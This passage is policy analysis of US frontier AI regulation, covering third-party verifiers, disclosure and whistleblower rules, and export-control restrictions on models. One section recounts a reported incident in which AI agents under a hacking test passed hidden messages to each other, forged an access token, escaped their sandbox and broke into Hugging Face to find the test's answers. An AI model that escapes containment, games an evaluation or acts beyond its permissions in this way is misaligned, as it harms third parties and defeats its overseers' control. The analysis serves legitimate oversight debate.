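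The sponsors then moved the frontier safety provisions from a draft of nearly 300 pages into a new bill, narrowed the preemption clause and reserved IVOs for the richest developers. This won over some critics. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though she still wanted changes.

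The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its energy and science committees on 23 July. The bill has six sponsors, three from each party. One of them, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

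Support has not yet led to a vote of the full House. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The annual compliance audit

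Every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer can impose strict conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them or taking notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, explains any material deviations, and assesses whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. A named lead auditor signs the report.

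King regards checking compliance as much lighter work than judging adequacy, and compares the two to checking that a student has answered the question and assessing the student's argument. That is probably right for commitments such as publishing a report on time. But if a framework promises to protect model weights against a hostile state, checking compliance takes as much expertise as almost anything an IVO would do.

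The audit's value also depends on how demanding the developer's framework is. The Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should rule out the weakest ones. But a developer with a vague framework would still pass more easily than one that had made precise promises, so the audit by itself gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

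Very large developers would need an IVO as well. To get a licence as an IVO, a firm would submit a plan setting out its test methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the firm was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

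The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

- the plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work
- the IVO is no longer independent of the industry
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has broken its duties under the act
- models it verified do not have acceptable risk controls.

An IVO can escape the last of these if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This is fair, but it encourages an IVO to protect itself by recommending every repair it can think of, and the developer may then overlook the important ones.

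IVOs get stronger access rights than compliance auditors. The developer must provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and the developer's security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. It reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer has no formal chance to soften the findings first. The developer has 14 days to set out its repairs, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether they are enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

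If an IVO determines that a model's lack of acceptable controls poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, a hesitant IVO could spend weeks weighing the evidence without missing the deadline. A duty to report serious unresolved evidence would be harder to postpone.

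These provisions do not require approval before release. A developer could release several models between two reports. The fines in the verification section cover failures to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to it, but not a refusal to make the repairs it recommends. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction appears among the rules for IVOs and may apply only to them.

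The system could also start very late, because very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first one with room for a client is licensed. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, the Under Secretary wrote the licensing rules within the required 180 days, and the first licence followed at the end of that year, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO. The first report might then not arrive until mid-2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. A single small IVO would start the deadline for every very large developer, even if it had room for only one of them.

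### What happens when the audited firm pays

Developers would choose their own auditors and IVOs. Credit ratings are the usual example of the risk. Before 2008, banks that put together mortgage securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before hiring the one that offered the best grade. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

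Part of this was honest error, since the agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices had rarely fallen. But important clients also seem to have received better treatment. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that investors during the boom demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similar securities from small issuers with the same ratings, and that the large issuers' securities later lost more value. The investors apparently suspected that the agencies had been lenient with their best customers.

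This matters more when an IVO has few clients. Suppose each client is worth $100 million to the IVO over the next five years, and that reporting a serious weakness makes a client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting then costs the IVO an expected $30 million. If it is caught hiding the weakness, it could lose its licence and therefore all its clients. An IVO with 20 clients would risk losing $2 billion, so even a 2% chance of being caught would make reporting the better financial choice. An IVO with two clients would risk only $200 million, so the chance would have to exceed 15%.

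Most people who check a company's work care about more than money, and a reputation for rigour could attract some clients. But the chance of being caught doing a poor assessment may well be low, because catastrophes are rare and a poor assessment will usually do no visible harm. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was hurt, or whose family member was killed or seriously injured, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

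The bill is more explicit about payment for compliance auditors than for IVOs, even though the auditors have the lighter job. It bans results-based fees for auditors but leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations. Those regulations will have to specify how an IVO can remain independent of the industry that provides most of its income.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether better rules can fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in a two-year randomised trial, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

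The researchers randomly chose 233 of the trial's 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as carelessness. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

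Some auditors worked under both systems, and the researchers found a similar improvement when they compared each auditor's reports across the two. Much of the improvement therefore evidently came from incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors. But the trial introduced most of the changes together, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fee and the repeated measurements.

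### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Paying verifiers from a central pool would transfer to AI most easily. It works with any number of clients, and it stops a developer from using the fee to reward or punish its verifier. Having the government assign verifiers would also transfer, at least in principle. In the calculation above, an IVO that can't lose a client by being honest has no financial reason to hide a weakness, even if the chance of being caught is small.

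In a tiny market, however, the government may have hardly any IVOs to assign. ARI proposes capping the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from one developer. Suppose the cap is 25% and there are five developers, each of which hires one IVO and pays the same fee. An IVO would then need at least four of the five as clients, so only one IVO could exist. The government would have no replacement to assign and could hardly revoke that IVO's licence. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, and IVOs could also earn money elsewhere, for example by testing AI systems for banks or insurers. Such outside work seems almost essential to make the threat of revocation credible.

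An inspector has to recheck a larger share of reports when there are few of them. If the inspector rechecks one report in five at random, an auditor who files 12 false reports has about a 7% chance of escaping detection. An IVO that files two false reports a year for its only client has a 64% chance. But five developers with two reports each would produce only ten reports a year, so the government could recheck part of every one.

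The harder difference is that some of an IVO's judgements can't be rechecked by measurement. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the numbers, and a government tester can rerun an IVO's cyber test. But no instrument measures whether a framework is adequate, and two honest experts could disagree about it. The Gujarat result therefore applies well to testing and compliance, but much less to adequacy. The Indian regulator could also penalise the plants that auditors caught, which gave plants a reason to clean up, so an IVO's honest report will achieve less if nobody can make the developer act on it.

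### Who should choose the verifier?

ARI would have government examiners do all the verification at first, because it thinks no healthy market for verification exists yet. Under its wider proposal, the government would also set binding minimum standards for developers' frameworks and receive quarterly reports on how far AI is automating AI research. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

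Private firms would enter in stages, and only for compliance work. An official would first have to certify that accredited firms had enough capacity to assess a given type of risk, such as cyber attacks. The government and one IVO chosen by the developer would then both examine each developer for that risk. Later, a second IVO, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. Fees would pass through a government-run fund, and both IVOs and government teams would rotate. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review, so the assigned IVO's assessment could expose an IVO chosen for its leniency.

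| Arrangement | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, under rules still to be written | Verifiers compete to please their clients |
| ARI's final stage | The developer chooses one IVO and the government another | Developers, through a government-run fund | It needs several IVOs for each type of risk |
| Unlicensed evaluators | The developer invites them | The developer, donors or the evaluators themselves | The developer can refuse access or stop inviting them |

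Unlicensed evaluation is the only one of the three arrangements that already works at all. METR and Irregular depend on developers for access to unreleased models, but they don't need a licence, so they can try unconventional methods that a licensing office might reject. Unlicensed evaluators would still be useful under either proposal. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors, apparently without separate licences, as long as the IVO remains fully responsible for their work. Outside groups can also test hosted models as ordinary customers and catch obvious mistakes in an official assessment.

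ARI's scheme handles conflicts of interest better than letting developers choose their own verifiers, but it depends heavily on government staff that Congress has not funded. Without them, nobody would carry out the examinations in its first stage. The FRONTIER Act would need less public money. A reasonable compromise would use private IVOs from the start, have the government assign them and pay them from a central fund, and use CAISI's small staff to recheck their most important tests.

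### Speed, talent and public judgement

Trahan's office argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King adds that a market would attract former engineers from AI companies and insurance experts, and that licensed firms could change their methods without waiting for Congress. The argument goes back to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

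The case for private verifiers is strong on talent, because federal salaries lag far behind those of AI companies. It is less clear on speed, since Britain's AISI, a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. King also expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But those are a customer's concerns, and a quick, cheap and lenient verifier would satisfy all of them. Only the regulator's power to revoke its licence protects the public from such a verifier, and regulators may hesitate to use that power in a small market. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four giant auditors remained. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, reportedly in part because they feared losing another.

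Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Such records would help any verifier, because one who arrives months after a release can otherwise learn only how the company now explains it.

The more basic objection is that whether a developer's controls are adequate is partly a political question. Under the FRONTIER Act, controls are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up cancer research but also add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. Based on expected lives alone, the model is acceptable if the research saves more than ten people a year. Someone who thinks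 society should give extra weight to avoiding huge disasters could reasonably reject it. The bill doesn't specify which view to apply, so the IVO would have to choose, and the developer could choose an IVO that shared its view. The test also allows more risk as models become more useful.

The government would license IVOs, set minimum requirements for frameworks and have the power to order new assessments. These powers limit what an IVO can approve, and supporters can argue that they keep the government in control. But they mostly govern an IVO's methods, and a private body would still make the judgement about a particular company. ARI would let private firms check compliance but never delegate judgements of adequacy to them.

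A small amendment could bring the FRONTIER Act close to that position. IVOs would report what they found, estimate the remaining risk and recommend fixes. The Under Secretary would then decide, using published criteria, whether the risk was acceptable. The Under Secretary would need enough technical staff to challenge an IVO's estimates, but the bill's office is unfunded and does not have them.

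## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

Testers and verifiers can judge only what developers show them, and the public learns only what somebody publishes. A transparent framework has to govern three flows of information:

- from developers to the government
- from developers and the government to the public
- from the government to the developers it regulates.

The flow of information from the government to developers gets the least attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that American security agencies should warn AI companies about attempts to steal their models and should share their own experience of securing computers. Some cooperation of this kind already exists. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Developers also need to know the government's rules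 and the reasons for its decisions.

### Public, confidential and classified

Anyone can read public information. Confidential information goes to named officials and reviewers, and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Classified information goes only to people with a security clearance. Most documents about frontier models contain a mixture, so it makes more sense to divide their contents than to assign each document to one tier:

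| Material | Public | Confidential | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks | Nearly the whole text | Details of how the developer protects its weights | Intelligence about who is trying to steal them |
| Model reports | Abilities, safeguards and who tested the model | Training methods | Usually nothing |
| Test results | Method, number of attempts and overall finding | Jailbreaks that still work | Questions and answers about weapons |
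| Incident reports | What happened, who suffered and what the developer changed | The first notice and the technical record | Evidence that a hostile state took part |
| Risks from internal use | Whether any internal model has crossed a danger threshold | Regular risk assessments | Findings of classified tests |
| The government's criteria and decisions | Rules, decisions and reasons | Trade secrets in the case file | Test questions and intelligence sources |

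CSET favors making much of this public. It wants companies to release enough evidence for outside experts to judge whether they follow their own frameworks, and to disclose who has access to the strongest abilities. It accepts that new abilities and incidents may need more careful handling, partly because officials may want time to prepare a response. But it warns that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad.

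Disclosure rules are hardest to set for internal models. If a company announces that an unreleased model can do something new, rivals learn that it is possible, which may save them a lot of work. But if nobody outside the company knows, the government will plan for weaker models than the ones that exist. Detailed confidential reports to the government, with a short public statement about thresholds, seem a fair compromise.

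### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted disclosure duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress displaces them first.

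The laws share most of their wording. All define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident".

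The main differences appear in the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
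| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
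| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes, with special rules for lawsuits | None | Yes, with fewer remedies |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's law is a little more demanding than California's. In New York, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and the state office can add reporting duties by regulation, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law to add them. New York also initially passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

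The fines are small. A developer that only just counts as large would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a first violation. The fines for hiding an incident also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under these acts if it doesn't.

The definition of a critical safety incident is a more serious weakness. All three laws list the same four kinds:

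- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour don't count.

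A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until somebody was hurt. By then the thief could have had the model for months. The laws also do not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, though California and Illinois encourage them to.

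### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the July break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems by themselves, from start to finish. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found flaws in Artifactory, used them to reach the internet, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

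The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leave each other messages in Artifactory and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the messages | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
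| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory | JFrog, which makes the program |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own tests | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

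The public account was still incomplete. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Four days later, news stories collected by the AI Incident Database reported that the agents had also broken into accounts at other companies. The public learned only in August that the behaviour had appeared inside OpenAI more than two months before the break-in, as CyberScoop reported. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

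Only California's law was in force at the time, and it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report the attack. All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies each part of that definition to the attack. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

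OpenAI's August report, published after that analysis, somewhat strengthens the case for deception, because one agent had gained administrator rights over Artifactory by submitting a forged access token. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, since the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured hacking skills. Still, a lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably have advised the company that it had nothing to report.

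If the incident had counted and all three laws had been in force, a deadline running from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 23 July to report in New York and Illinois and until 4 August in California. The company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before either deadline. The laws would have made a difference only if the deadline ran from 5 July, when staff discovered the takeover of Artifactory. New York and Illinois would then have received a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California might have received one on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

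Even an early report might not have prevented the attack. It would have had to include little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualified. OpenAI's own staff knew far more than that and still restarted the tests on 7 July. But a duty to explain the takeover to an outsider within three days might have brought it to senior staff's attention. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

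### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require developers to establish what an incident means before reporting it, when reports are supposed to help people find that out. They would require reports of loss of control or stolen weights even if nobody was harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act came closer to this. It counted a frontier model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

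A broader definition would bring in many more reports. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, an office would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read eight short notices a week but not investigate them all. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. For urgent ones, a developer could send a brief notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem.

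The full account should answer the questions outsiders were asking in July. How hard was it to escape the test environment? What instructions and incentives did the models have? How long did the company take to notice, and had it seen anything similar before? Officials won't think of every question in advance, so they also need the power to demand documents and interview staff.

California's experience supports this. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general began investigating after the attack, and that the state sued OpenAI in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and points to its own technical report and an independent one. The court has not yet decided who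 is right, but the figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation, not from SB 53's reporting system.

### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees usually see a problem before anyone outside the company. California forbids a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors.

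California also makes it easier for employees to win in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal or similar retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Illinois has similar protections and channels, but not these rules on proof and fees. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

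The main gap is the narrow definition of a covered employee. Both California and Illinois limit the term to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, and would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries employees of AI companies is legal. CSET therefore proposes a secure line to a federal body for reporting companies whose actions don't match their public commitments, possibly with payments to compensate whistleblowers for damage to their careers.

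CSET suggests that complaints about developers could go to either the testing centre CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The bureau seems better, because CAISI depends on developers' cooperation, and collecting complaints about them might make that cooperation harder to get.

Stronger whistleblower protection would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack. There is no public evidence that OpenAI silenced anyone. One team noticed the agents' behaviour in May, but the information apparently never reached the people who needed it. Whistleblower laws are more useful when a company understands a danger and hides it.

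### Who should judge a redaction?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

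That reason may well be sincere. If the evidence showed which methods worked, publishing it could help rivals catch up and leave governments with less time to prepare. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which consideration mattered more. It helps that METR saw the full evidence and told readers how important the missing part was. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which nobody could have discovered from that report alone.

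The state laws leave this judgement to the developer. A company may redact a document it publishes under the law where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. None of the laws gives officials a routine right to read that text. In Illinois the private auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the company may redact the auditor's report before showing it to the state.

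The original RAISE Act would have given the attorney general access to a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor and the bill's sponsor later replaced much of the text with California's. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official review unredacted documents.

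A developer knows best what is sensitive, but it has an interest in hiding anything embarrassing. An evaluator like METR knows the material and has less reason to hide it, but it needs the developer's permission to do further evaluations. A public official with technical staff should therefore decide what to redact, after the developer proposes redactions and the evaluator comments on them. If the official rejected a redaction, the developer could ask a court to review the decision before anything became public. Redactions that protect trade secrets could expire after a year unless the developer renewed them, since research methods in this field become outdated quickly.

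### The case for secrecy

A detailed account of how one model escaped its test environment could help someone else attack a similar system. A description of a new training method helps rivals, including foreign ones. Companies can also suffer for being open. OpenAI complained that California's lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that voluntary reporting exposes the most forthcoming companies to more scrutiny than the others. This is mainly an argument for requiring the same reports from every company.

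Delaying public disclosure addresses much of the concern that it would help attackers. OpenAI privately told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory in early July and described it publicly in August. Delay works for software flaws because someone can fix them in the meantime, but instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon remain dangerous however long a company waits. Only disclosure to the public should be delayed. Companies that the agents have attacked need to know immediately, because stolen login details keep working until someone changes them. Other companies that use the same software may need a warning too, and a government that receives incident reports is well placed to send one.

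Summaries protect secrets, but they leave out a lot and let their writers choose what to mention. The states' annual reports, for example, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Readers may learn very little from them about how to prevent the next serious incident, yet still guess which company had the last one, because there are so few frontier developers.

A reviewer who sees the full text can check whether a summary is fair, but must also be able to pass on what matters. California and Illinois explicitly let officials send the federal government incident reports, but not summaries of risks from internal use. New York allows both. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the federal government would take the lead in a national security emergency and has more of the necessary expertise.

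These methods deal reasonably well with unpatched flaws and trade secrets. The case for permanent secrecy is convincing for knowledge about weapons, but much weaker for the date of an incident, the list of companies affected or the text of a framework, because these would rarely help an attacker.

### The least a government should publish

Governments have their own reasons to prefer secrecy, such as avoiding criticism of a bad decision. The United States has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Executive Order 14409 gives no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for partners based on the functions they perform. Published criteria would help companies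 that want early access to protect their systems, and make it harder for officials to favour their friends.

A government that tests or restricts frontier models should publish at least the following:

- the rules, including their legal basis, the kinds of model they cover, each deadline and the official who makes each decision
- the criteria for trusted partners and, unless this would put them at risk, their names
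- for each completed test, the version of the model, the dates, the general method and the overall finding
- every restriction order and the reasons for it, without details that would help an attacker
- yearly figures for tests, missed deadlines, incident reports and rejected redactions.

The government can disclose what a threshold measures without revealing classified test questions. For example, it could describe a cyber threshold as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the test network and the passing score secret. Developers would then know roughly what to expect, and an inspector with a security clearance could check that officials applied the same score to everyone.

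## The power to restrict a model and the limits on it

A restriction order is a government order that delays, limits or withdraws a model. Legislators can write the power to issue one in four ways, which differ mainly in who has to prove something:

- Prior approval: the developer can't release a model until officials agree, so it has to show them that the model is safe enough.
- A power to delay: officials can hold a release for a fixed period without proving that the model is dangerous. When the period ends, the developer can go ahead unless officials have grounds for a further order.
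- An emergency order: officials can stop a model because of a specific danger. They have to show that the danger exists, though they may act first and present their full evidence later.
- Withdrawal after release: officials take away a model that people already use. The burden is again on them, and they ought to show that a milder measure would not be enough, because customers depend on the model.

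The burden of proof matters because tests often end inconclusively. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would give real help to someone planning a biological attack, and they can't be more certain than that. Under prior approval, the developer probably can't release the model. Under a power to delay, the developer can release it when the delay ends. Under an emergency power, the developer might never have to wait, since officials would struggle to show that the danger was real.

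### Two restrictions in the summer of 2026

On 10 June, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

He used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly, mainly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

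Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

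Both grounds were new for a model. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to let the department control remote access was still before Congress.

The letter followed a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other models.

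On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. The government had asked for this but had not ordered it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", since the company had been planning an open launch.

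A letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

### What the companies could contest

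Anthropic seems to have had very little notice. Politico described "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). OpenAI had more notice because it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch.

Neither company's customers learned the reasons. Anthropic at least received a letter that cited its legal grounds. But it is still unclear how the company resolved the government's concerns, so another developer cannot tell from the episode what to fix.

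Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre. His answer is hard to reconcile with press accounts that CAISI had little influence on the order. Kessler also said that is-informed letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

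Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the evidence in a letter sent on 18 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. Within five weeks, two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills on restricting models.

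Anthropic had few good ways to appeal. It could apply for a licence or sue, but the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A plaintiff has to make a narrower argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers. One Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on that ground. But courts usually dismiss a case once the government drops the disputed measure, and an 18-day restriction can easily end before a judge rules.

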